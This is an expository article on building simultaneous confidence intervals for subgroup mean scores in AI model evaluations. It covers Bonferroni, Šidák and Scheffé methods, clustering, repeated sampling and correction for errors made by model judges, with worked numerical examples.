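# Simultaneous confidence intervals for subgroup mean scores in model evaluation

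## What a joint confidence statement promises

Simultaneous confidence intervals are a set of ranges, one for each of several unknown quantities, built so that all of them contain their true values at once with a stated probability, usually 95%. An ordinary 95% confidence interval gives that assurance for only one quantity. Statisticians began to take the difference seriously in the 1950s, largely through John Tukey and Henry Scheffé's work on multiple comparisons. The difference matters whenever one dataset yields many estimates, as it does in evaluations of AI models. An evaluator runs a model on a few thousand test items, scores each answer, and publishes the average score for every language, age band or difficulty level, so a single run can easily produce dozens of averages.

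Most published averages have no interval. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics. When intervals do appear, readers tend to use them to answer questions about the whole table, such as which group the model serves worst. Intervals made for one average at a time are poorly suited to such questions.

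### One subgroup

A subgroup is a set of test items, or of people, that share an attribute or combination of attributes. The estimand, meaning the quantity an evaluation tries to estimate, is here the model's true mean score on one subgroup. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test items as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. The true mean is the model's average score over that population, while the evaluator knows exactly how the model scored on the test items.

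The intervals depend on which mean they are meant to cover. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", the performance on the wider population of similar questions. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, one run measures its benchmark accuracy exactly. Its generalized accuracy remains uncertain because a different sample of questions could have given a different score. Subgroup claims are nearly always about generalized accuracy. A claim about a model's performance in Swahili, for example, is usually meant to apply beyond the forty Swahili questions in the test. The estimand from here on is therefore the mean over the wider population.

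Call the true mean of subgroup k μₖ. The evaluator has nₖ scored items from it, and their average, the sample mean x̄ₖ, is the estimate. The standard error is the estimated standard deviation of that average over repeated sampling, or roughly how far the average would wander if someone drew fresh items again and again. For items scored 0 or 1, Miller gives it as

SEₖ = √( x̄ₖ(1 − x̄ₖ) / nₖ )

and the textbook 95% confidence interval as x̄ₖ ± 1.96 × SEₖ. With 160 items and an observed accuracy of 0.80, the standard error is 0.032 and the interval runs from 0.74 to 0.86. With 40 items the standard error doubles to 0.063, and the interval runs from 0.68 to 0.92.

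The 95% describes the procedure. If many evaluators each drew their own 160 items and computed an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain μₖ. This long-run proportion is called the coverage. Any single interval either contains the true mean or does not, and the evaluator cannot tell which. Actual coverage can fall below 95%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations with known true accuracies and found that textbook 95% intervals on 100 items contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The arithmetic below assumes 95% coverage, so it slightly overstates how well the textbook formula performs for small subgroups.

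### Twenty subgroups at once

Suppose an evaluation has 2,000 items, each scored 0 or 1, in 20 disjoint subgroups. The subgroups might be languages, each with its own independently drawn questions. Ten subgroups have 160 items and ten have 40. Suppose also that the model's true accuracy is 0.80 in every subgroup. No real evaluator would know this, but assuming it makes errors easy to spot, because any apparent difference between subgroups is noise.

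The evaluator computes a 95% interval for each subgroup. These are pointwise intervals, meaning that the stated coverage holds for each estimand taken alone. The set of all estimands that one guarantee is meant to cover is the family, here the 20 true means, and the probability that every interval in the family contains its estimand is the joint coverage. Write Lₖ and Uₖ for the lower and upper ends of interval k, and α for the error probability that the evaluator will tolerate (0.05 for a 95% statement). Pointwise coverage requires

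for every k: P( Lₖ ≤ μₖ ≤ Uₖ ) ≥ 1 − α

while simultaneous intervals must satisfy

P( Lₖ ≤ μₖ ≤ Uₖ for every k ) ≥ 1 − α.

The second line differs from the first only in having "for every k" inside the probability. The 5% allowance for error now covers all 20 subgroups together instead of each one separately. *Efficient Targeted Learning of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Multiple Subgroups* (2022), a paper on medical treatment effects, compares the two kinds of interval. They have the same centre and standard error but different critical values, the number of standard errors by which the interval extends on each side. The paper's joint guarantee is exact only in the limit as the sample grows, so it is only approximate with subgroups of 40.

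How far do pointwise intervals fall short of the second line? Because the subgroups share no items and the evaluator drew the items independently, the 20 intervals succeed or fail independently, and the chance that all of them succeed is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If a table reports valid 95% intervals for twenty independent subgroups, all twenty contain their true means only about 36% of the time. The expected number of misses is 20 × 0.05 = 1. Exactly one interval misses in 38% of such tables, exactly two in 19%, and three or more in the remaining 7 or 8%. With 50 independent subgroups, the chance that every interval contains its true mean drops to 8%, and with 100 it is below 1%.

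The figure of 36% joint coverage assumes that the errors are independent. If they all rose and fell together, the twenty intervals would tend to cover or miss their true means together, and joint coverage would be much closer to 95%. The expected count of one miss doesn't require independence, because expected values add even when the errors are dependent.

The individual intervals are still valid. Someone who chose a single language of interest before the run gets the full 95% coverage for it, which is the main argument for leaving intervals unadjusted. That coverage is no longer guaranteed if they choose the language based on the results.

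### The lowest score among equals

People reading a table of 20 subgroups look for the lowest score rather than picking one at random. In the 2,000-item evaluation, the lowest observed score will be about 0.70, even though every subgroup's true accuracy is 0.80.

A 40-item subgroup has a standard error of 0.063, and the lowest of ten such averages is typically about one and a half standard errors, or ten points, below the true score. The exact binomial calculation gives a matching expected minimum of 28 correct answers out of 40 across the ten small subgroups. The large subgroups rarely score that low, so the apparent worst subgroup is a small one in close to nine runs out of ten. The best observed score will be about 0.89, so an evaluator who compares the best and worst languages will report a disparity of about 19 points even though the model has none.

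Plotting the intervals helps, but only partly. A subgroup with 28 correct out of 40 has a textbook interval from 0.56 to 0.84, which still contains 0.80, so that table would not mislead a careful reader. But if the errors follow a normal curve with the standard errors given above, then over many runs the 95% interval around the lowest-scoring subgroup misses its true mean more than a quarter of the time. Each of the 20 intervals has a 5% chance of missing before anyone looks at the data, but choosing the lowest score favors intervals that miss.

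Simultaneous intervals deal with exactly this. If all 20 intervals contain their means, then so does the one around the lowest score, or around any other score that catches someone's eye. So the interval for the selected subgroup contains its true mean with probability at least 95%, and the evaluator does not have to say in advance which subgroup that will be. (A valid bound on the lowest true mean, which may belong to some other subgroup, is a further problem.)

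*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows how much this kind of noise inflates the usual summaries of disparity between groups. It derives that the expected variance of the observed group scores is the true variance between groups plus the average squared standard error. In the 2,000-item evaluation, the true variance is zero and the average squared standard error is 0.0025, so the observed scores will scatter around their common true value with a standard deviation of about five points.

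Their own simulation was similar to this one, with 5,000 observations in 100 groups that all had a true score of 0.8, and the uncorrected variance came out too high. They also computed 95% bootstrap intervals for the uncorrected variance by repeatedly redrawing the data with replacement, a method many evaluators would try first. Across 1,000 simulated datasets, these intervals never contained the true value of zero, whether the groups were of equal or unequal size. A variance cannot be negative, so noise can only push the estimate above zero, and an interval around an inflated estimate can easily miss the true value.

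### Intervals on a real heatmap

Real evaluations can have much larger families than 20. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models refuse hateful requests equally often whichever minority group the request targets. They ran 14 models on about 2,000 prompts for each of 13 groups in English and nine in Portuguese. Their heatmaps show each model's refusal rate for each group minus that model's average. The English heatmap has 182 cells (14 models by 13 groups), and the Portuguese one has 126.

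For each cell, the researchers resampled the prompts 1,000 times and computed a 95% interval. They summarize the intervals, which average 4.3 percentage points wide in English and 4.5 in Portuguese, with none wider than about ±2.5 points. The intervals are pointwise, so a reader who chose one model and one group beforehand could treat that cell's interval as an ordinary 95% interval. Across all 308 cells, one should expect about 15 intervals to miss the true mean, with no way of telling which ones, and the paper offers no joint guarantee.

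The lack of a joint correction hardly matters for the paper's main finding. The largest models refused prompts about Black people at rates at least 15 points above their own averages. A margin of ±2.5 points implies a standard error of about 1.3, so 15 points is nearly twelve standard errors. A joint correction for all 308 cells would roughly double the margins, to about ±5 points, still far smaller than a 15-point deviation. The correction also matters little for the finding that refusal rates within one model vary by up to 42% with the group. Comparing the highest and lowest groups exaggerates the difference, but if all 13 groups had the same true refusal rate, these standard errors would produce a gap of only about four points by chance.

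For a weaker cell, with a deviation of three points, the individual interval would exclude zero but a joint one would not. Brito and colleagues also claim more than their intervals support. They report that about 31% of the English intervals and 33% of the Portuguese ones cross zero, and that no cell changed sign in any resample. If the intervals are the middle 95% of the resampled values, as is usual, these statements cannot both be true, because an interval that crosses zero has at least 25 of its 1,000 resamples on each side. So for about a third of the cells, the data do not show whether the model protects the group more or less than average, even before adjusting for the number of cells. The intervals also do not account for scoring errors. A majority vote of three language models decided what counted as a refusal, and it agreed with human labels on 90.5% of a validation set.

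Evaluators can also use pointwise intervals to argue that groups do *not* differ. *LMOD+* (2025), a benchmark for models that interpret eye images, gives a 95% bootstrap interval for each model, task and age or gender subgroup. It finds that the intervals for people aged 40 to 60 and for those over 60 mostly overlap, and concludes that there is no clear evidence of strong demographic bias. The number of comparisons does little to weaken this conclusion, because joint intervals would be wider and overlap more. But overlap is weak evidence that groups are the same, because wide intervals can overlap even when the groups differ. Two 40-item subgroups whose true accuracies were ten points apart would usually have overlapping intervals. Arawjo similarly objects that reading overlapping error bars by eye does not establish which model is best. Such comparisons call for an interval on the difference.

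### What belongs in the family

A joint confidence statement must specify the family of intervals it covers. In the 2,000-item evaluation, the obvious family is the 20 subgroup means. If the evaluator tests three models on the same items and wants one guarantee for the whole table, the family has 60 members, and pointwise intervals would miss three times on average. If the aim is to compare every subgroup with every other, the family has 190 differences. A larger family protects the reader against more kinds of picking and choosing, but it makes every interval wider, even for a reader who only wants to know about one language.

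No formula determines the right family, but some choices are wrong. If an evaluator computes 20 averages, picks the five most interesting and constructs joint intervals for only those five, the guarantee is much weaker than it seems, because the five were selected from all 20. Teaching notes on statistical mistakes from the University of Texas say to base the calculation on the number of tests done, whether or not all of them are reported. The same rule applies to intervals. Publishing only five of the 20 is harmless if the joint guarantee covers all 20, because it then also covers any subset, however it was chosen.

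The joint 95% covers only the 20 means in the original family. Suppose the evaluator sees a low score for one language, splits that language by difficulty, and finds that the hard items score very low. The mean on those hard items was not one of the 20, so the joint 95% does not apply to it. The evaluator could have named every combination of language and difficulty before the run and accepted wider intervals for the larger family, or could now collect fresh items for the combination that looked bad.

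## Standard errors and correlations of subgroup means

Once the evaluator has chosen a family, every method of building simultaneous intervals starts from the subgroup means and their covariance matrix, a square table with one row and one column per subgroup. The diagonal entries are the squared standard errors. Every other entry is a covariance, which measures how strongly the errors of two subgroup means rise and fall together. Dividing a covariance by the product of the two standard errors gives a correlation, a number between −1 and 1.

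For 20 subgroups, the covariance matrix has 20 variances and 190 covariances. In the 2,000-item evaluation, all 190 covariances are zero because the languages share no items and the evaluator drew each language's questions independently. Real evaluations often cross languages with topics or translate one set of questions into many languages, which makes the covariances nonzero.

*Data Reuse and the Long Shadow of Error* (2026) explains why standard errors and correlations are enough to construct simultaneous intervals. In large samples, the errors of many common statistics, including sample means, jointly follow a multivariate normal distribution, even when the statistics share data. The shape of that distribution depends only on the variances and correlations. Knowing the correlations allows narrower joint intervals, but an error in the correlation matrix affects every interval built from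 it.

### The standard error of one mean

A score that can only be 0 or 1 equals its own square, so its average square is the same as its average, μ. Its variance is therefore μ − μ², or μ(1 − μ). The variances of n independent scores add up, and dividing the total score by n divides its variance by n². That leaves

Var(x̄) = n μ(1 − μ) / n² = μ(1 − μ) / n.

The standard error is the square root of the variance of the subgroup mean, with the observed x̄ in place of μ. At an accuracy of 0.80, a single score has variance 0.16, so the standard error is 0.032 for 160 items and 0.063 for 40, as given earlier. Halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

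For scores with partial credit, Miller estimates the variance from the scores themselves:

SE = √( Σᵢ (sᵢ − x̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ),

where sᵢ is the score on item i. The 0/1 formula would overstate the standard error here, because scores between 0 and 1 vary less than all-or-nothing scores with the same mean. Miller found this mistake in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models. Both formulas also have a weak spot in small subgroups: if the model answers all 40 items correctly, they give a standard error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues advise against such normal-approximation formulas below a few hundred items.

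### New items, or the same items again

The standard error also depends on which of NIST's two quantities the evaluator wants, benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Let pᵢ be the probability that it answers item i correctly. The variance of a single score then splits into two parts,

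μ(1 − μ) = B + W,

where B is the variance of pᵢ between items and W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the randomness within an item. If the model answers each of n items R times, the squared standard errors are

generalized accuracy: SE² = (B + W/R) / n

benchmark accuracy: SE² = W / (nR).

B drops out of the second line because a repeat of the evaluation would use the same items.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both parts for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem. For the median model, B made up 74% of the variance of a single score. With the same share in the running example, B is 0.119 and W is 0.041, which gives these standard errors:

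| Calculation | 160 items | 40 items |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized accuracy, one answer per item | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| Generalized accuracy, five answers per item | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| Benchmark accuracy, five answers per item | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Five answers per item, all treated as independent | 0.014 | 0.028 |

The last row shows the easy mistake of counting 160 items with five answers each as 800 separate items. The result is half the correct figure for generalized accuracy and twice the correct figure for benchmark accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found nearly these ratios in their data, with pooled intervals 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. In their simulations, pooled 95% intervals contained the population mean only 60 to 72% of the time.

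The remedy for generalized accuracy is simple. The evaluator averages the R answers to each item and applies the partial-credit formula to the n item averages. For benchmark accuracy, the evaluator needs at least two answers per item, because a single answer cannot separate W from B. NIST shows the practical difference on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions: the usual simple-average intervals are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark itself without differing significantly on the wider population. (NIST also fits regression models that pool information and narrow the intervals further, at the price of extra assumptions.)

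Benchmark accuracy is sometimes the right target. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, recommends it for comparing models on one published benchmark or auditing a fixed bank of questions. Ye gives the extreme example of a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Its benchmark accuracy has no sampling error, but the ordinary formula gives each score the largest possible variance.

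Repeated answers reduce only W. For Zhou and colleagues' median model, even unlimited repetition would narrow an interval for generalized accuracy by 14%, because about 80% of the problems were passed on all five runs or failed on all five. These figures come from one benchmark and a fairly low temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. In Miller's hypothetical example, where item difficulties are spread evenly between 0 and 1, repetition can remove up to two-thirds of the variance, which narrows the interval by about 42%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the remaining variance irreducible, although comparing two similar models on the same questions cancels much of it.

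Lowering the temperature to get steadier answers can backfire. In another of Miller's examples, a model answers true/false questions with success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so each probability becomes 0 or 1. W falls to zero, but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated sampling does not reduce B.

### Items in clusters

The formulas so far require independent items. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage tends to get several of them wrong. Miller's clustered standard error adds a term for pairs of items from the same cluster:

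SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − x̄)(s_jc − x̄) ),

where s_ic is the score on item i of cluster c. The inner sums run over all pairs of different items within a cluster. If scores within a passage are unrelated, the products average out to about zero and the ordinary standard error returns. If they always agree, each passage counts as a single observation. On DROP, a benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller computed a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model, against 0.44 from the ordinary formula. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, the clustered figure was only 10% larger.

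A rule of thumb from survey sampling, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, helps to estimate the effect of clustering. If every cluster has m items and any two scores in a cluster have correlation ρ, clustering multiplies the variance of the mean by 1 + ρ(m − 1). Suppose the 160 items of one language were four questions on each of 40 passages, with ρ = 0.3. The variance would be 1.9 times as large, and the standard error would rise from 0.032 to 0.044, as if the subgroup had only 84 independent items. For a 40-item language with ten such passages, the standard error would rise from 0.063 to 0.087.

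Ten passages are also too few for the clustered formula to work well. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small. A subgroup can fall below this minimum even when the whole benchmark is well above it. In one analysis with 22 clusters in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), a bootstrap designed for few clusters raised the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect) from 0.0002 to 0.0018. The result was still significant after this ninefold increase, but a borderline result would not have been.

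Later work estimates the same standard error in other ways. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software that resamples whole clusters instead of single items. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits a mixed model, a regression that gives each cluster and each question its own random shift, which lets it handle many language models and uneven clusters at once. The mixed model agrees with Miller's formula when all pairs of questions within clusters have the same covariance. If some passages have nearly identical questions and others have varied ones, Miller's formula still estimates the right variance, but the mixed model uses a single pooled value. Mandujano Reyes also found that a mixed model fitted to weakly clustered 0/1 scores can estimate all its variance components as zero, and an evaluator who missed this would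 unknowingly report unclustered standard errors.

### Scores from a model judge

Many evaluations have no answer key and use a second language model to mark the answers. Let q₁ be the probability that this judge accepts a correct answer, and q₀ the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. The share of answers that it accepts is then, on average,

a = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) μ + (1 − q₀).

Judging errors therefore shrink the differences between subgroups. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a true gap of ten points appears as a gap of six.

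Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, undo the shrinkage by solving this equation for μ. They estimate q₀ and q₁ from a calibration set, in which humans have marked m₀ answers as incorrect and m₁ as correct. With hats for estimates, the corrected score and its variance are

μ̂ = (â + q̂₀ − 1) / (q̂₀ + q̂₁ − 1)

SE² = [ â(1 − â)/n + (1 − μ̂)² q̂₀(1 − q̂₀)/m₀ + μ̂² q̂₁(1 − q̂₁)/m₁ ] / (q̂₀ + q̂₁ − 1)².

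The first term in the brackets is the ordinary sampling variance, and the other two come from not knowing the judge's error rates exactly. The final division increases all three terms, because correcting for the shrinkage also magnifies the noise.

With the error rates above and 100 human labels of each kind, the correction raises the standard error of a 160-item subgroup at 0.80 from 0.032 to 0.069, and that of a 40-item subgroup from 0.063 to 0.117. Even with unlimited human labels, the larger subgroup's standard error would still be 0.055. Skipping the correction is worse, however. In Lee and colleagues' simulations with this judge, 1,000 test items and 200 human labels, the corrected 95% intervals covered the true value about 95% of the time. Uncorrected intervals almost never did, except at the few accuracies where the judge's two kinds of error canceled.

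When one calibration set serves every subgroup, a misjudged error rate shifts all the corrected means at once, even if the subgroups share no test items. The covariance between two corrected means comes from the last two terms of the variance formula, with each square replaced by the product of the two subgroups' values. In the example, the corrected means of two languages with 160 items each have a correlation of 0.38.

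Sharing the labels is only valid if the judge errs at the same rates in every subgroup. If it is more lenient in Swahili than in English, a pooled correction leaves a bias in both. Collecting 200 human labels in each of 20 languages would avoid this, but those 4,000 labels are twice as many as it would take to mark all 2,000 answers in the evaluation by hand. Another method, prediction-powered inference, adds the average difference between human and judge marks to the judge's average. Lee and colleagues show that this estimate is biased when the true accuracy differs between the calibration and test data, which is likely when one calibration set serves subgroups with different accuracies.

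### Overlapping subgroups

Suppose the evaluator also reports scores by topic, so that an item can count towards both a language and a topic. Take two subgroups j and k with nⱼ and nₖ items, of which they share nⱼₖ. The covariance of their means is the sum of the covariances between every item in one and every item in the other, divided by nⱼnₖ. If the items are independent, a pair contributes only when both members are the same item. That happens nⱼₖ times, and each time the contribution is the variance of one score, σ². So

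Cov(x̄ⱼ, x̄ₖ) = nⱼₖ σ² / (nⱼ nₖ).

The standard errors are σ/√nⱼ and σ/√nₖ. Dividing by both cancels σ² and leaves

Corr(x̄ⱼ, x̄ₖ) = nⱼₖ / √(nⱼ nₖ).

If a 160-item language and a 250-item topic have 40 items in common, their mean scores have a correlation of 40/200, or 0.2. If the evaluator also reports those 40 items as a subgroup, its mean has a correlation of 0.5 with the language mean and 0.4 with the topic mean. Subgroups also overlap in clinical trials, since each patient belongs to an age group, a sex and a disease stage. *ATHOS* (2026) computes the same ratio for the patient subgroups of the HIV trial ACTG 175 and gets an average of 0.27.

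The ratio is exact only if the scores have the same mean and variance in both subgroups and in their overlap. That is true in the running example, where the accuracy is 0.80 everywhere, but in a real evaluation one subgroup may be harder than the other. *Robustness of testing procedures for confirmatory subpopulation analyses* gives a more general formula for treatment effects that uses the variance within the overlap and the variance of each subgroup.

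With item-level scores, an evaluator can estimate the whole matrix directly and allow for clusters at the same time. For each cluster c and subgroup k, add up the deviations sᵢ − x̄ₖ of the cluster's items that belong to k, and call the total Dₖc. Then

Cov(x̄ⱼ, x̄ₖ) ≈ Σ_c Dⱼc Dₖc / (nⱼ nₖ).

*LUCID* (2026), a method for evaluating the reasoning of language models, uses a general version of this calculation and treats all the steps of one problem as a cluster. Setting j = k gives Miller's clustered variance, apart from a negligible difference between n and n − 1. If every item is its own cluster, only items shared by both subgroups contribute to the covariance.

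The formula also shows that the means of disjoint subgroups can be correlated, because one cluster may have items in both. MGSM, a benchmark of school mathematics, has 250 problems, each translated into ten languages. Within one language no two questions come from the same problem, so the ordinary standard error is fine for each language's mean. But a problem that is hard in one language is usually hard in the others, so a sample of unusually hard problems lowers all ten means.

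Miller's clustered standard error for the overall MGSM score was 1.88 times the ordinary one, so the variance was about 3.5 times as large. If the ten language means have equal variances and every pair has the same correlation r, that factor is 1 + 9r, and r is about 0.28. The language means are therefore about as correlated as those of the overlapping patient groups in ACTG 175, even though the languages share no items.

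### Errors that no standard error covers

Standard errors measure only the random variation from sampling items. If the sampling method favours certain items, the mean converges to the wrong value, and adding more items only narrows the interval around that value. This happens in a language evaluation if, for example, the Swahili questions come from simpler texts than the questions in other languages.

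Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, study such selection bias for models that predict yes/no outcomes. One of their simulated selection rules keeps 80% of the negative cases in both of two groups, but 50% of the positive cases in the first group and 25% in the second. If half the cases in each group are positive, and a model gets 60% of the positive and 90% of the negative cases right in both groups, its true accuracy is 75% in each. In the selected data, its accuracy would be 78.5% in the first group and 82.9% in the second. With 20,000 selected cases per group, each 95% interval would extend about half a point on either side, and neither would come near 75%. Adjusting the intervals for joint coverage would not correct this, because both are centred on the wrong value. Pfohl and colleagues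 stress that nobody can detect such errors from the selected data alone, without knowing how the selection worked.

They also show that accurately measured gaps are easy to misread. Even with unlimited, representative data, the best possible predictor generally performs differently across groups, because some groups' outcomes are more predictable than others'. So they suggest comparing each subgroup with the whole population, reweighted to have the same mix of relevant characteristics. In census data, reweighting accounted for more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups when models predicted income than when they predicted public health insurance. However, a gap may disappear after reweighting even though the model fits one group's cases badly.

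## Dividing the error probability among subgroups

The simplest way to build joint intervals is to give each subgroup a share of the allowed error probability. Suppose an evaluator has 20 subgroups and accepts a 5% chance that any interval misses. Each interval then gets an error probability of 0.05/20, or 0.25%, which makes it a 99.75% interval. This is called the Bonferroni correction, after the mathematician whose inequalities justify it. Dunn (1961), in *Multiple Comparisons Among Means*, applied it to confidence intervals and published tables of critical values.

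### Why the division works

Let M be the number of intervals, out of m, that miss their true means. In any run with at least one miss, M is at least 1, so the probability of a miss cannot exceed the average value of M. Expected values add even when errors are dependent, which gives

P(at least one miss) ≤ E[M] = P(interval 1 misses) + … + P(interval m misses) ≤ m × α/m = α.

This is the union bound. It makes no assumption about how the errors of different subgroups are related. The guarantee holds even if the subgroups overlap, contain translations of the same problems or rely on the same judge calibration set. It requires only that each interval actually has coverage of 1 − α/m.

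The bound is loose because it counts a run with three misses three times. With 20 independent subgroups this hardly matters: the joint coverage is 0.9975²⁰, or 95.1%. If all 20 errors always rose and fell together, the joint coverage would be 99.75%, and the intervals would be much wider than necessary. (Methods that estimate the correlations can recover some of that width.)

### Šidák's version

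For independent subgroups, the evaluator can hit 95% exactly. If each interval has error probability α′, all m succeed with probability (1 − α′)ᵐ. Setting this equal to 1 − α gives

α′ = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m).

With 20 subgroups, α′ is 0.00256 instead of Bonferroni's 0.0025. The critical value falls from 3.023 to 3.016, so both round to 3.02.

Šidák (1967), in *Rectangular Confidence Regions for the Means of Multivariate Normal Distributions*, proved that the same critical value is safe for dependent estimates too, as long as they are jointly normal. Write tₖ for the standardised error of subgroup k, which is the estimate minus the true value, divided by the standard error. Šidák's inequality is

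P( |t₁| ≤ c₁, …, |tₘ| ≤ cₘ ) ≥ P( |t₁| ≤ c₁ ) × … × P( |tₘ| ≤ cₘ ),

whatever the correlations. The right-hand side is the joint coverage under independence, so correlation of either sign can only help.

The proof starts with the probability that the other errors stay within their limits, given a fixed value of t₁. When t₁ is zero, the other errors are centred on zero. As t₁ moves away from zero, the centres of the errors correlated with it also move away from zero, which leaves less of their bell-shaped distribution inside the symmetric limits. Small errors in the other subgroups are therefore at least as likely when t₁ is small as they are overall. Repeating this step for each subgroup shows that the probability of all the errors staying within their limits is at least the product of the individual probabilities.

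Khatri proved the inequality independently. Mathematicians long suspected that a more general result, the Gaussian correlation inequality, was true, and Thomas Royen eventually proved it. *Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality* (Latała and Matlak, 2015) explains the proof in detail. With this result, an evaluator can multiply the coverage probabilities of whole families of intervals to get a lower bound on their joint coverage. If one set of intervals covers all the languages with probability 97.5% and another covers all the topics with probability 97.5%, they cover all the languages and topics together with probability at least 95.06%, even though languages and topics share items. This is slightly more than the 95% that the union bound guarantees. *A refinement of the Šidák-Khatri inequality and a strong Gaussian correlation conjecture* (2024) gives conditions under which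 Šidák's critical value guarantees joint coverage greater than 1 − α.

For model evaluations, Bonferroni is usually the better choice. Šidák's 1967 proof covers standard errors that are either known or unknown but equal. Evaluators normally estimate a separate standard error for each subgroup, and Šidák recommended Bonferroni for that case. In large samples the uncertainty in the standard errors stops mattering, but even then Šidák's value would narrow the intervals by only about a quarter of one percent.

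### How the critical value grows

This table gives the critical values for 95% joint coverage under the normal approximation. The last column shows the Bonferroni margin for a subgroup with 160 items and an observed accuracy of 0.80. Scheffé's method, in the fourth column, covers a much larger family.

| Subgroups | Bonferroni | Šidák | Scheffé | Bonferroni margin, 160 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
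| 1 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 | ±6.2 points |
| 5 | 2.58 | 2.57 | 3.33 | ±8.1 points |
| 20 | 3.02 | 3.02 | 5.60 | ±9.6 points |
| 100 | 3.48 | 3.47 | 11.15 | ±11.0 points |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 4.05 | 32.78 | ±12.8 points |

Going from one subgroup to 20 widens every interval by 54%, but going from 20 to 1,000 adds only another 34%. The reason is that the tails of the normal curve thin out extremely fast. The probability of a standardised error beyond ±c is at most e^(−c²/2). Setting that bound equal to α/m and solving for c gives

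c ≤ √( 2 ln(m/α) ).

The critical value c grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of subgroups. Multiplying the number of subgroups by ten adds only a little over 4 to c², and even a million subgroups would need a critical value of just 5.45. An evaluator choosing between 20 and 40 subgroups therefore need not worry much about the correction. The greater drawback of finer subgroups is that each one has fewer items.

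These figures rely on the tails of the normal curve, where it fits small samples worst. Dunn also tabulated critical values for Student's t distribution, which accounts for the standard error being estimated when the scores are normal. For 20 intervals, the critical value rises from 3.02 under the normal curve to 3.23 with 40 degrees of freedom, about right for a subgroup of 41 items, and to 4.01 with 10 degrees of freedom. For a single interval, it rises from 1.96 to 2.02 and 2.23, respectively.

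### Unequal shares

The union bound allows unequal shares of α. If interval k has error probability αₖ, the guarantee holds for any α₁, …, αₘ that sum to α, as long as the evaluator fixes them before seeing the scores.

An unequal division is useful when one subgroup matters most. Suppose a company will launch a product in Swahili first and gives that language half the total error probability, 0.025. The other 19 languages share the remaining 0.025. The critical value for Swahili falls from 3.02 to 2.24, which makes its interval 26% narrower. The critical value for each of the other languages rises to 3.21, which makes their intervals only 6% wider.

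Giving small subgroups a larger share of the error probability helps less. In the 2,000-item evaluation, the ten small languages, with 40 items each, have a joint margin of 19.1 points at an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 9.6 points for the ten large languages, with 160 items each. If the evaluator assigns an error probability of 0.0049 to each small language and 0.0001 to each large one, the margins for the small languages shrink to 17.8 points and those for the large ones grow to 12.3. Collecting six or seven more items for each small language would narrow its interval about as much, without widening the others.

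The evaluator can also divide one interval's share unequally between its two ends. Someone who only wants to know how low each subgroup's mean might be can assign the whole 0.25% to the lower limit, which makes the critical value 2.81 for 20 subgroups. Bonferroni's guarantee still holds for one-sided limits, but Šidák's inequality is for two-sided intervals, and its one-sided counterpart can fail when errors are negatively correlated.

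Choosing the shares after seeing the scores breaks the guarantee. An evaluator who gave the full 5% to whichever language scored lowest would be computing a pointwise interval for a subgroup selected by its score. The shares can depend on the number of items in each subgroup if those numbers don't depend on the scores.

### Scheffé's method

Sometimes the evaluator wants to make claims about combinations of subgroup means and can't list them in advance. They might weight the languages by number of speakers, or compare the average of the African languages with the average of the European ones. Each of these is a linear combination a₁μ₁ + … + aₘμₘ. Scheffé's method gives simultaneous confidence intervals for all such combinations, including those the evaluator thinks of after seeing the results.

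There are infinitely many linear combinations, so the union bound is no help. Scheffé instead finds the worst one. For independent subgroups, let bₖ = aₖ × SEₖ. The standardised error of the combination is Σ bₖtₖ / √(Σ bₖ²), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|Σ bₖtₖ| / √(Σ bₖ²) ≤ √( t₁² + … + tₘ² ).

The two sides are equal when the weights bₖ are proportional to the errors tₖ, which is the combination that fits the noise best. A limit on the sum of squares on the right therefore bounds the error of every combination. With normal errors, that sum follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. For 20 subgroups, its 95% point is 31.4, and the square root of that, 5.60, is the critical value. The critical value is the same for correlated estimates, but the standard error of each combination then includes their covariances.

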